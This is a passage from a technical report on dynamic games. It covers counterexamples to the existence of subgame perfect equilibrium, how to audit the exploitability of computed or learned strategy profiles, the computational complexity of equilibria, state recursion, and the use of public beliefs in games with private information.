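All these games have smooth value functions, so the one-stage game at each date is well behaved. But with continuous actions, a later player's choice between equally good actions can make an earlier player's payoff jump.

Suppose player 1 chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and player 2 sees it and picks L or R. Player 2 gets 0 from L and a − 1/2 from R, while player 1 gets a if player 2 picks L and 0 if player 2 picks R. Player 2 therefore picks L when a is below 1/2 and R when it is above, and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. If player 2 picks L when indifferent, player 1's best choice is 1/2. If player 2 picks R when indifferent, player 1 wants to get as close to 1/2 as possible without reaching it, so player 1 has no best choice.

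A finite game doesn't have this problem, because player 1 always has a best option on a finite list. In the continuous game, breaking player 2's tie in player 1's favour repairs the backward step. But when several earlier players want the tie broken in different ways, there may be no way to break it that repairs the step.

### A game with no subgame perfect equilibrium

*The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves* (Harris, 1990) gives a three-period example in which no way of breaking the ties works. Payoffs are continuous, and the action sets are closed, bounded and independent of earlier moves.

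In period 1, two gamblers, A and B, choose numbers a and b between 0 and 1. Two greyhounds, C and D, receive an injection of size a + b. In period 2, the dogs choose their finishing times c and d, also between 0 and 1. In period 3, two referees separately name a winner. Each referee gets d for naming C and c for naming D, so both prefer to name the faster dog and are indifferent if the dogs tie.

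Gambler A gets 1 − a if both referees name C and −1 − a otherwise. Gambler B gets 1 − b if both name D and −1 − b otherwise. Only the first referee's verdict affects the dogs' payoffs. The winner gets twice its finishing time, and a loser that finishes at time x gets 1 − (a + b)(1 − x). Each dog therefore wants to run slowly, but not so slowly that it loses when winning would give it a higher payoff.

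If a + b is positive, each dog chooses its time at random between 1/2 and 1. The probability of a time no later than x is

G(x) = (2x − 1)/(2x − 1 + (a + b)(1 − x)).

Against this distribution, a dog that runs in time x has an expected payoff of

2x(1 − G(x)) + [1 − (a + b)(1 − x)]G(x) = 1

for every x between 1/2 and 1, so it is willing to randomise. A tie has probability zero, the referees always agree, and each dog wins half the time. Gambler A's expected payoff is −a and gambler B's is −b. Each gambler would therefore like to reduce any positive contribution, and the only possible equilibrium has a = b = 0.

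Without an injection, however, both dogs finish at 1/2, and the referees are indifferent. Suppose they independently name C with probabilities p and q. Gambler A gets 2pq − 1, and gambler B gets 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − 1. Either gambler could get almost 0 by making a tiny contribution, so in equilibrium both payoffs must be at least 0. This requires pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) both to be at least 1/2, so they must sum to at least 1. The sum reaches 1 only if the referees always name the same dog, but then one of the products is 0. One gambler therefore always gains by contributing a little, and the game has no subgame perfect equilibrium.

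When there is a tie, a public coin toss can let the referees agree on a winner without favouring either gambler, as the random race did. If both referees name C after heads and D after tails, each gambler has an expected payoff of 0 and no reason to contribute. Harris proves that letting players see a public random signal at the start of each period restores the existence of equilibrium in a large class of games with continuous payoffs. Robson, Harris and Reny (1995), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, argue that this is the smallest robust change to the equilibrium concept that restores existence. The published article uses a simpler two-period example.

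Approximate equilibria also exist without the coin. Suppose A contributes 0.001, B contributes nothing, and the referees name D after a tie. Only A can gain by deviating, and the gain is always less than 0.001 because A must still contribute a positive amount to avoid a loss.

According to Harris, the public signal is unnecessary both in games with only finite action sets and in two-player zero-sum games, where the choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the values.

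### What chance moves add

Games with continuous payoffs and suitable action sets have pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibria when players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and face no chance events. If a chance move is added, such an equilibrium may not exist. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* explains a five-stage counterexample that Luttmer and Mariotti published in 2003.

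Player 1 chooses a_1 between 0 and 1, and then player 2 chooses a_2 from the same range. Chance draws a number x uniformly between −(2 − a_1 − a_2) and 2 − a_1 − a_2. Players 3 and 4 then move in turn. If x is negative, their choices give player 1 a payoff of 2a_1 and player 2 a payoff of a_2. If x is positive, the payoffs are a_1 and 2a_2. Before the draw, players 1 and 2 therefore expect payoffs of 1.5a_1 and 1.5a_2.

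If both choose 1, the interval shrinks to a single point, so x must be 0. Players 3 and 4 are then indifferent, and their choices can produce several pairs of payoffs. In every pair where player 2 gets more than 1, player 1 gets 1.

Suppose player 1 has chosen 1. Player 2 can get a payoff as close to 1.5 as they like by choosing a number just below 1. Player 2 therefore has a best choice only if choosing 1 gives them at least 1.5, which leaves player 1 with a payoff of 1. But player 1 could get almost 1.5 by choosing slightly less than 1, after which player 2 would choose 1. Whatever players 3 and 4 do at x = 0, either player 1 or player 2 has no best choice.

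The problem comes from the single point at which chance's move is not random. If we widen the interval by a small ε on each side and make players 3 and 4 indifferent whenever x is between −ε and ε, there is an equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 both choose 1 and get 1.5. Even when they are indifferent, players 3 and 4 act differently for negative and positive x, so the sign of x serves as a coin toss.

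*Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* turns this into a general theorem. Under continuity conditions on actions, payoffs and transition probabilities, a subgame perfect equilibrium exists when no single outcome of a chance move has positive probability. Periods in which only one player moves don't need a chance move. The condition on chance moves ensures that the set of possible average continuation payoffs includes every mixture of its members. The set also contains all its limits, which rules out the problem that arose when both players chose 1 in the counterexample. Backward induction can then continue to the previous period.

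### Choosing an equilibrium in infinitely many states

Even if every one-stage game has an equilibrium, choosing one separately in each state can leave a player's expected value undefined, so that backward induction can't continue. Suppose next period's state is a random number between 0 and 1, and each state has one equilibrium worth 1 to a player and another worth 2. If we choose the equilibrium worth 2 on a set of states so irregular that its length is undefined, and the other one elsewhere, then the probability of getting 2 is undefined, and so is the player's expected value.

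The selected strategies must therefore be measurable, which means regular enough for us to calculate the probabilities and averages in the game. Here we could choose the better equilibrium in every state. In general, equilibria can appear or disappear as the state changes, so we need a measurable selection theorem. Such a theorem guarantees a measurable choice if the set of equilibria in each state is nonempty and closed, and varies measurably with the state.

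Rieder used this approach in 1979 to prove that Markov equilibria exist in a broad class of finite-horizon games. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *Existence of ǫ-Nash Equilibria in Nonzero-Sum Borel Stochastic Games*, describe Rieder's main condition, setwise continuity. It requires the probability that the next state lies in any measurable set to change continuously with the players' actions. Expected continuation values are then continuous in the actions, even if the values themselves are discontinuous in the state. If current payoffs are also continuous and the action sets are closed and bounded, each one-stage game has an equilibrium, though players may need to randomise.

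A random shock fixes the problem in the earlier example. Suppose player 2 sees a plus a random error, distributed uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and chooses R if the total is above 1/2. A tie now has probability zero, so it doesn't matter how player 2 would break it. Player 1's expected payoff changes continuously with a, and the best choice is 0.4.

The fishery doesn't satisfy Rieder's condition. The catches determine the next stock exactly, so the probability that the next stock equals a particular number jumps from 0 to 1 when the catches reach the level that produces it. The formula shows that the fishery still has an equilibrium, which is possible because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

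Mertens and Parthasarathy, in *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games*, require an even stronger form of continuity, in which the probabilities of all sets of next states must converge together. They call this assumption "rather strong" and note that it excludes future states that are exact functions of current actions. It holds if each player has finitely many actions. Their theorem also covers endless games and gives subgame perfect equilibria. However, the strategies may depend on the future payoffs that players currently expect as well as on the state, so players may behave differently after two histories that lead to the same state.

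Hellwig and Leininger (1988) address the same issue in *Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information*, for games in which players move one at a time. Earlier theorems established that subgame perfect equilibria exist, but the strategies could depend on the whole history. This matters because only history-dependent strategies work in the cake-eating example.

The 2015 version of *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* includes an oligopoly model that illustrates the difference. Firms see a random demand shock and then choose their outputs, and the price depends on both current and past outputs. The shock has a probability density, so the paper's theorem guarantees a subgame perfect equilibrium. Rieder's condition fails if the state includes past outputs, because the firms' actions determine that part of the next state exactly. The two theorems therefore leave open whether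 the model has an equilibrium in Markov strategies.

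## Checking approximate solutions and solving large games

The examples so far were small enough to solve exactly. In larger games, a numerical solver stops once its errors fall below some tolerance, and a program that learns by playing stops when it reaches its time limit. The resulting profile usually fails the one-shot check by small amounts at many states, so we need to measure how much a player could gain in total by deviating.

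### Auditing a computed profile

An audit of a Markov profile σ has four steps:

1. Recalculate the true values V_i,t(s) instead of relying on those the solver has stored.
2. Calculate B_i,t(s), the most that each player i could get against the others' fixed strategies.
3. Subtract to find the player's largest possible gain, D_i,t(s) = B_i,t(s) − V_i,t(s).
4. At every date and state, report the largest of these gains across the players. This is the exploitability of σ there.

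The profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when all these numbers are zero.

Published scores combine the players' gains in different ways. Adalat and colleagues define exploitability as the largest gain, as this report does, but in their experiments they report the sum of the gains, known as NashConv. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average. If one player can gain 0.06 and the other nothing, the maximum and the sum are both 0.06 and the average is 0.03. If each can gain 0.03, the maximum and the average are both 0.03 and the sum is 0.06.

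### How small errors add up

Let ε_t be the largest one-shot gain available to any player in any state at date t, and let D_t be the largest total gain. A player who chooses b_i now and then plays a best reply gets at most D_t+1 more from the next period on than by returning to σ_i. With W_i,t(s,b_i) again standing for the payoff from choosing b_i and then returning to σ_i, the best action b_i satisfies

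B_i,t(s) ≤ W_i,t(s,b_i) + δD_t+1 ≤ V_i,t(s) + ε_t + δD_t+1.

Subtracting V_i,t(s) gives

D_t ≤ ε_t + δD_t+1, with D_T+1 = 0.

If ε_t = 0.01 at every date, δ = 0.9 and T = 3, then D_3 is at most 0.01, D_2 at most 0.019 and D_1 at most 0.0271. With 20 periods, the bound on D_1 is 0.088, and it stays below 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 however long the game lasts. Without discounting, the bound is 0.01 times the number of periods. No smaller bound holds for every game, because a player who could collect an extra 0.01 in each of three periods, without affecting anything else, would gain exactly 0.0271.

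We can also use the bound to work out how accurately we must solve each one-stage game. To keep the total gain below 0.01 over 20 periods with δ = 0.9, the one-shot gains must stay below about 0.0011. If we measure these gains with continuation values that may be wrong by up to η, we have to add 2δη to each, because both payoffs in the comparison may be off by up to δη.

For example, suppose a learning program finds the equilibrium of the three-period shared-stock game in which both players restrain until the last period, but each player still experiments in periods 1 and 2 by choosing to take with 5 percent probability.

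| Period | Value under the profile | One-shot gain | Total gain | Bound on the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.575 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 6.666 | 0.146 | 0.176 | 0.178 |

The true gain in period 1 is slightly below the bound because the other player may destroy the stock before period 2.

### A low score at the start

Measuring exploitability only at the initial state can miss large gains from deviating at other states. In the entry game, "out, fight" has zero exploitability at the start, but after entry the incumbent gains 2 by accommodating instead of fighting.

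Suppose σ reaches state s at date t with probability ρ. Player i can follow σ until then and switch to a best reply only in that state, so

D_i,1(s_1) ≥ ρδ^(t−1) D_i,t(s).

This limits the later gain, but only loosely if ρ is small. With δ = 0.9, a starting score of 0.001 allows a gain of 0.12 in a state that play reaches in period 3 with 1 percent probability. If ρ = 0, the starting score sets no limit. An audit should therefore list the states with the largest gains and how often play reaches them.

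### How the work grows

Backward induction solves a one-stage game for every date and state, so a dynamic game with 100 states and 20 periods requires solving 2,000 one-stage games. Each one-stage game has a payoff table with a cell for every action profile. If each player has ten actions, the table has 100 cells with two players, 100,000 with five and ten billion with ten. The number of states often grows exponentially with the number of players too. In *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) identify this growth and the multiplicity of equilibria as the two main computational problems in applied work on competition between firms.

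Checking an approximate solution requires the same averages over the other players' actions, but it doesn't require solving for an equilibrium. If the other players don't randomise, the check uses only one cell of the payoff table for each of the player's own actions.

The difficulty of solving a one-stage game depends on its type.

| One-stage game | What we compute | Work required |
|---|---|---|
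| Only one player has a choice | The action with the highest payoff | One comparison per action |
| Two players with opposed payoffs | A Nash equilibrium | A linear program |
| Any other payoffs | A Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete, even with two players |
| Any other payoffs | A correlated equilibrium | A linear program |

PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is a network too large to write out, in which every point has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. Given a point where a path begins, we have to find another point where a path begins or ends. Such a point must exist, but following the arrows to it may take exponentially many steps. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and no known algorithm solves one in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022)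 notes that computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with general payoffs is PPAD-complete.

A dynamic game with one period and one state is a static game, so a method that quickly solved every finite-horizon game would quickly solve every static one. Farina's statement that backward induction solves finite-horizon games efficiently therefore assumes an efficient way to solve each one-stage game. Infinite-horizon games can also be hard to solve. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* proves that, in infinite-horizon discounted games, finding even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium in strategies that don't depend on the date is PPAD-complete.

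### What correlated equilibrium makes easier

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an action profile from a known distribution p and privately tells each player their own part of it. No player can gain by disobeying. For every player i, recommended action a_i and alternative b_i, this requires

Σ_a_-i p(a_i,a_-i) [Q_i,t(s,(a_i,a_-i)) − Q_i,t(s,(b_i,a_-i))] ≥ 0.

The payoffs Q_i,t are known numbers, so these conditions are linear in the probabilities p. A linear program can therefore find a solution in time polynomial in the size of the table. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so p must be a product of separate probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear.

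Suppose two firms each decide whether to enter a market with room for one. A lone entrant gets 2, two entrants lose 1 each, and a firm that stays out gets 0. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 2/3 and expects 0. If a mediator tosses a coin to choose the entrant, each firm expects 1. Neither firm gains by deviating from the mediator's choice, because the chosen firm would give up 2 by staying out and the other would lose 1 by entering.

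Backward induction works with correlated equilibria too, since it needs only a value for each player in each state. But the players need a mediator in every period, so the result usually isn't a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which players randomise independently. The conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are weaker still. Players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation, so they might gain by disobeying a particular one after hearing it.

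These weaker concepts don't always make infinite-horizon games easier to solve. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) cites three proofs that even coarse correlated equilibria are intractable in these games if strategies can't depend on the date. This problem doesn't arise in finite-horizon games, because we already know next period's values when we solve the current one-stage game.

### Working backward through states instead of dates

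In some games, the states have a natural order even without a last period. For example, two console makers may compete for a fixed group of customers who each buy only once. Total sales never fall, so we can first solve the states in which everyone has bought, then those with one customer left, and so on. With five customers, there are 21 possible combinations of sales, which form six groups by total sales.

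Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, call a game directional if part of its state can move in only one direction, whatever strategies the players choose. The rest of the state can move back and forth. Their method, state recursion, sorts the states into groups by repeatedly removing those that lead to no other remaining state. It then solves the groups in the order they were removed, working back to the beginning of the game. If the part that moves in one direction is the date, this is ordinary backward induction.

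A state may last for many periods, so its own value can appear on both sides of the equation. In an endless version of the shared-stock game with δ = 0.9, the stock can be lost but never restored. The lost state is worth 0, which leaves the value V of an intact stock. We consider only strategies that don't depend on the date:

- If both players restrain, V = 3 + 0.9V, so V = 30.
- If both take, V = 2.
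- If each restrains with probability p, taking yields 2 + 2p and restraining yields 1 + 2p + 0.9pV. Indifference requires V = 2 + 2p and 0.9pV = 1, so p is about 0.40 and V about 2.80.

The endless game therefore has three such equilibria, compared with more than a billion Markov perfect equilibria in the 20-period version.

State recursion can also succeed where repeatedly updating guessed values fails. Iskhakov and his co-authors note that researchers who used such updating on the console game reported that it didn't always converge and often oscillated. State recursion always finishes if we can find an equilibrium in each group, because the number of groups is fixed in advance.

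### Finding every equilibrium

Iskhakov and colleagues also describe a way to list all the equilibria. They number the equilibria of each one-stage game 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write the equilibrium chosen in each as a string of digits, with later parts of the game on the left. In the three-period shared-stock game, the first digit is for period 3 and the last is for period 1. Period 3 has one equilibrium and the other periods have three each, so the strings are 000, 001, 002, 010 and so on up to 022, nine in all.

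We get the next string by adding one to the last digit, carrying to the left when the choices for a digit run out. The point at which a digit carries can change, because the number of equilibria early in the game can depend on which ones we choose later. Only the parts of the game that come before the changed digit need solving again. If each smaller game has finitely many equilibria and we can find all of them, this search finds every Markov perfect equilibrium in which strategies depend on the date only if it is part of the state. If we can find only some of them, the search still gives equilibria of the whole game, but not necessarily all of them.

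They test the method on two firms that compete on price and can buy the latest technology to cut their costs. Costs never rise, so the game is directional. When the firms decide at the same time, each smaller game has one, three or five equilibria.

| Decisions | Possible cost levels | Equilibria of the whole game | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 3 | 127 | 0.008 seconds |
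| At the same time | 4 | 46,707 | 0.334 seconds |
| At the same time | 5 | 192,736,405 | 45 minutes |
| In turn | 5 | 1 | 0.006 seconds |

With three cost levels, the search goes directly from one of the 127 valid strings to the next. Trying three choices in each of the 14 states would mean checking 3^14, or about 4.8 million, strings. The search's running time is proportional to the number of equilibria, so it is fast only when there are few.

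### A market with new entrants and permanent exit

Many models of entry and exit aren't directional, because a market can go from one firm to two and back. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) shows how to order the calculation in one such game. At most two firms are active at a time. Their technology can improve but never gets worse, and new firms start at the lowest level. In each period, an active firm either pays a cost κ to stay or leaves permanently for a payoff of 0.

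Suppose two firms with the best technology would both lose by staying together, but either would profit by staying alone. In a symmetric equilibrium, both randomise, so staying must be worth the same as leaving, which is 0. We therefore know the value of this situation without knowing what would happen later. If the profit π and the cost κ are constant, the value v of a firm after both have stayed satisfies

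v = δ(π + max{0, v − κ}).

This equation doesn't involve any other market situation. With δ = 0.9, π = 0.5 and κ = 1, the solution is v = 0.45, so each firm would lose 0.55 if both stayed. If a firm that stays alone has a value of 4, each firm stays with probability (4 − 1)/(4 − 0.45), or about 0.85.

The algorithm then solves the other situations in a fixed order. With two technology levels, it starts with a weak firm facing a strong one, then takes a strong firm that is alone or faces a weak one, then two weak firms, and finally a weak firm alone. Abbring and colleagues call this "Fake Backward Induction" because it treats a situation in which identical firms may leave as an end point, even though the game can continue.

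They consider only symmetric equilibria in which a stronger firm never leaves while a weaker one stays. Under their assumptions, such an equilibrium exists and is essentially unique, and computing it for their main example takes 10.2 seconds on one processor core. The method doesn't yet extend to three firms because it relies on a firm being at least as well off alone as with an equally strong rival. This can fail when the market has room for three firms, since a strong rival can help by discouraging two weaker firms from entering.

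### Learning when the transition probabilities are unknown

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a) are known. If they aren't, a program can estimate them by playing the game many times, then use backward induction on the estimates. Another method, Nash-Q learning, estimates the payoffs Q_i,t(s,a) directly. When action profile a leads from s to s′, the program updates its estimate to

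(1 − α) × old estimate + α × [r_i(s,a) + δV_i,t+1(s′)],

where V_i,t+1(s′) is player i's payoff in a chosen Nash equilibrium of the estimated one-stage game at s′. If α is one divided by the number of visits so far, the estimate is the average of the results.

Adalat and colleagues prove that Nash-Q converges in finite-horizon games if the program keeps trying every action profile in every state that play can reach and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof works backward from the last period, where the estimates converge because terminal payoffs are known. The values used one period earlier then converge too, and so on back to the start. In the limit, exploitability at the initial state falls to zero.

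The theorem also requires that small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in the chosen equilibrium's payoffs. Suppose that in period 2 of the shared-stock game, the stock survives with probability 5/9 if both players restrain. Then restraint against a player who restrains is worth 3 + 1.8 × 5/9 = 4, the same as taking. If the estimated probability is slightly too high, joint restraint is an equilibrium worth about 4, but if it is slightly too low, the only equilibrium is for both to take, which is worth 2. A program that picks joint restraint whenever it is an equilibrium may keep switching between these values, so the estimates for period 1 may never settle.

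This guarantee doesn't say how many games the program must play. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a bound by Liu and co-authors for games with several players and general payoffs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the amount of play required to be within ε of equilibrium is proportional to

T^5 S² × (number of action profiles) / ε²,

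where S is the number of states. Halving ε multiplies this by 4, doubling the horizon multiplies it by 32, and adding a player with ten actions multiplies it by 10.

The 2025 paper's own algorithm is designed to save memory in games between two players with opposed payoffs. With 100 states, 20 periods and ten actions per player, a full table of transition probabilities has 20 million entries, while a table of Q-values has only 200,000.

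Other researchers aim for coarse correlated equilibria. Players can learn these by tracking their own actions and payoffs, so they don't need a table of all action profiles. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) studies how fast they can learn this way.

### Learned strategies in eight games

Adalat and colleagues tested several learning methods on eight games in which each player's goal depends on the whole path of play. In four of them, a guard pursues one or two intruders on a grid. The guard protects a target in the "classic" versions and tries to touch an intruder in the "capture" versions. The other four are a stag hunt repeated 20 times and three games about collecting coins, harvesting apples and claiming territory.

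In two of the methods, IPPO and IQL, each player learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment. The PR2 versions add a model of how opponents will respond. Some runs also reused recorded play, relabelled to show what would have counted as success if the player had been at a different stage of the goal. The researchers trained each method five times and tested the resulting strategies on 1,000 new games per run.

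Each player in turn received some extra training to look for profitable deviations while the other players' strategies stayed fixed. The last column below is the sum of the players' estimated gains. The success rate is for the most successful player in each game, using the method that worked best for that player.

| Game | Players | Method | Success rate | Gains found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic pursuit | 2 | PR2-IPPO | 0.979 | 0.000 |
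| Capture pursuit | 2 | PR2-IPPO | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Classic pursuit | 3 | PR2-IQL with relabelling | 0.975 | 0.008 |
| Capture pursuit | 3 | IQL with relabelling | 0.969 | 0.002 |
| Coins | 2 | IPPO with relabelling | 0.503 | 0.044 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | Nash-Q with relabelling | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Harvest | 4 | IQL with relabelling | 0.817 | 0.206 |
| Territory | 2 | IQL | 0.923 | 0.031 |

Nash-Q finished only the stag hunt within the 96-hour limit, so the other seven results come from methods with no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Some players also did much worse than they appear to in the table. In two-player classic pursuit, the intruder succeeded 2 percent of the time, against a target of 75 percent. The coin game and the stag hunt were the only games in which every player reliably met their target. Missing a target doesn't rule out equilibrium in the other games, since a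 player can do poorly in equilibrium.

Seven of the eight totals are below 0.05, the tolerance the researchers chose. But in two-player capture pursuit, the search found no gain for the guard, even though the guard could gain about 0.13. The researchers calculate that the guard's minimax probability of touching the intruder is about 0.130, so against any intruder strategy, the guard has a reply that succeeds at least that often. Under the learned strategies, the guard's success rate was 0.000.

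### Why a limited search gives only a lower bound

No strategy gives a player more than a best reply does, so if we know an alternative strategy's payoff exactly, the gain from switching to it is a lower bound on exploitability. If a search finds a gain of 0.1, the profile isn't an equilibrium. Finding no gain doesn't prove that the profile is an equilibrium, because the search may have missed one.

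If we estimate the payoffs from sample games, even the lower bound is uncertain, because luck can make a worthless deviation look profitable. Adalat and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, which raises the total further. They calculate that with 32 test games and two players, the 95 percent margin of error for each gain is about 0.52, ten times their tolerance. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 3,500 games.

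Several search methods show how a low score can arise:

- *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three deviating strategies with different methods and keeps the best. This makes it less likely to miss a gain, but all three may still fall short.
- For poker, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) uses a search that considers only four actions at a time and assumes that nobody bets afterwards.
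- *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) distinguishes gains within the set of strategies a program has already discovered from gains in the full game. If the best discovered strategy gains 0.02 and the best possible one gains 0.15, a score based on the first misses 0.13.

A thorough search can also take longer than training. In the poker paper's experiments on other games with several moves, training took less than 4 hours per run, while estimating exploitability took up to 12 hours.

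To show that exploitability is small, we need an upper bound on what the best reply can achieve. If the game is small enough, we can get one by calculating the best reply's value exactly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) does this for five benchmark games in which players have private information, using a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree.

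Otherwise, we can propose numbers U_i,t(s) and check that U_i,T+1(s) ≥ g_i(s) and that

U_i,t(s) ≥ Σ_a_-i σ_-i,t(a_-i | s) [r_i(s,(b_i,a_-i)) + δ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,(b_i,a_-i)) U_i,t+1(s′)]

for every action b_i, date and state. Working backward shows that B_i,t(s) can't exceed U_i,t(s), so player i can gain at most U_i,t(s) − V_i,t(s). The numbers can come from any source, including a neural network, but the inequality must hold at every state, not just at those in a sample. Unless the game has some structure that lets us check many states together, this takes about as much work as computing the best reply itself.

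## Games in which players have private information

So far, every player has known the current state before acting. But suppose an incumbent firm knows its own costs, and a possible entrant knows only that these costs are high with probability 0.6 and low with probability 0.4. The entrant gains 1 by entering if costs are high and loses 1 if they are low.

The entrant can't tell whether it is in the high-cost or the low-cost game, so it has to make the same choice in both, and we have to solve them together. Backward induction on the true state would solve them separately and have the entrant enter only in the high-cost game, which is a strategy it can't follow. The entrant's decision doesn't start a subgame, because a subgame must begin at a single history that every player knows. If the costs stay hidden until the end, the only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame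 perfect.

The entrant must assess the probability that costs are high, which may depend on what the incumbent has done and why. How much harder this makes the recursion depends mainly on whether past actions reveal information that still matters.

### Shocks that last one period

In the easiest case, each player's private information affects only current payoffs and is drawn independently each period. Koh (2022) describes a standard example in *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure*. Two firms decide each period whether to be active, and each sees a shock to its own profit but not to its rival's. The public state records which firms were active last period, because a firm that was inactive must pay a cost to enter. Past shocks contain no information about later ones, so the firms need no other record of the past.

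The backward recursion then needs only two changes. V_i,t(s) becomes the value before the shocks are drawn, and each one-stage game becomes a static Bayesian game. There, a player's strategy is a rule assigning an action to each piece of private information the player might have. The rules form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if every action they prescribe is a best reply given what the player knows. Koh proves that, in infinite-horizon games, a profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of these static games. The proof uses the one-shot deviation principle, so the result also holds when there is a last period.

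Suppose each of two firms earns 1 if it alone is active and loses 1 if both are. Entry costs 1, an inactive firm gets 0, and the shock to an active firm's profit is uniform between −2 and 2. If a firm's average payoff from being active is m, it is active with probability (2 + m)/4. In the last period, if the rival is active with probability p, m is 1 − 2p for a firm that was active before and −2p for one that wasn't. Solving the two firms' equations together gives their equilibrium probabilities of being active.

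| Active in the previous period | Probability of being active now | Value before the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 1/2 each | 0.5 each |
| One firm | 2/3 for that firm, 1/6 for the other | 0.89 and 0.06 |
| Neither firm | 1/3 each | 0.22 each |

One period earlier, with δ = 0.9 and neither firm active so far, entering also improves a firm's position in the last period. The improvement is worth 0.6 if the rival stays out and 0.4 if it enters. Each firm therefore enters with probability 0.42 instead of 1/3. The calculation never requires knowing what either firm believed about the other's earlier shocks.

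If shocks persist, a rival's past actions are evidence about its current profits. Koh notes that equilibria quickly become intractable in this case, because players must track the whole history and apply Bayes' rule to it. Researchers may also be wrong about what firms observe. Koh therefore defines a Markov correlated equilibrium. Its predictions include those of every Markov perfect equilibrium that could arise if the firms observed more than the researcher assumes.

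### Using the public belief as the state

When private information does matter later, we can sometimes recover a commonly known state by using what everyone can infer from public information. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, develop this method for two players:

1. Divide each player's information at date t into a common part, which both players have, and a private part p_i.
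2. Calculate the public belief π, which is the probability of each combination of the state and both players' private information, given the common information alone.
3. Let each player choose a rule γ_i that assigns an action to every possible p_i.
4. In the last period, solve a static Bayesian game for each possible π, and record the expected payoffs as V_i,T(π).
5. Move back one period, add the discounted value of next period's belief to current payoffs, solve again for each π, and continue to period 1.

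To justify the third step, Nayyar and colleagues replace the players with "virtual players" who see only the common information and choose the rules. Any strategy in the original game corresponds to a way of choosing rules, with the same payoffs, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria. But the virtual players have no private information, so they always all know the state, π.

Write z for the new public information that appears after the players act, and F_t(π,z) for the belief it leads to. For each p_i, the action γ_i(p_i) must maximise

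E_π[r_i(s,(a_i,γ_j(p_j))) + δ V_i,t+1(F_t(π,z)) | p_i]

over player i's actions a_i, where j is the other player. If one virtual player conditions only on π, the other gains nothing by using more of the public history. With finite sets of states, actions and observations, each Bayesian game has an equilibrium if players can randomise, so the method always finds an equilibrium of the whole game. Nayyar and colleagues call it a common information based Markov perfect equilibrium.

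The method relies on the strong assumption that the public belief doesn't depend on the strategies the players have used. This is why F_t contains π and z but not the rules γ_i. The assumption holds if all observations and actions become public after one period. It also holds if actions affect payoffs but neither the state nor what players learn about it. It can fail if information takes two or more periods to become public.

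### A two-period example

Nayyar and colleagues apply the method to a game in which the state is 0 or 1, with equal probability at the start. Player 1 sees the state, and player 2 sees a signal that is correct with probability 2/3. Both choose 0 or 1, after which the state, the signal and the actions become public. Each player minimises their own total cost, without discounting. The table lists player 1's cost first.

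| State and player 1's action | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, player 1 chooses 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| State 0, player 1 chooses 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State 1, player 1 chooses 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| State 1, player 1 chooses 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the actions differ, the next state is 1 with probability 3/5. If they match, the probability is 3/4 after state 0 and 1/2 after state 1. Period 1 can produce 16 public records, but they lead to only three beliefs, so we need to solve only three Bayesian games for period 2.

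In each of the three, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose 1 whatever they see. Player 2 then has no cost, and player 1's expected cost is the probability that the state is 1.

In one equilibrium for period 1, player 1 chooses the opposite of the state and player 2 chooses the opposite of the signal. Suppose player 1 sees state 1. Player 2 will choose 0 with probability 2/3, so both of player 1's actions have an expected current cost of 1/3. But choosing 0 makes the actions more likely to match, which lowers the expected cost in period 2 from 0.567 to 0.533. Player 1 therefore chooses 0 only for its effect on the next state. Over both periods, player 1's expected cost is 47/60, or about 0.78, and player 2's is 1/3.

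In general, the number of Bayesian games can grow exponentially with the horizon, because there may be a different belief for each public history.

### When beliefs depend on strategies

The entry game at the start of this section violates the assumption if the incumbent sets a price in period 1 and the entrant sees it before deciding whether to enter in period 2. A low-cost incumbent always sets a low price. A high-cost incumbent can set a high price, or imitate the low-cost one by setting a low price at a loss of 1. The high-cost incumbent gains 2 if the entrant stays out, and there is no discounting.

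The same public history leads to different beliefs depending on the incumbent's strategy. A low price proves that costs are low if high-cost incumbents never imitate low-cost ones, but it leaves the probability of high costs at 0.6 if they always do.

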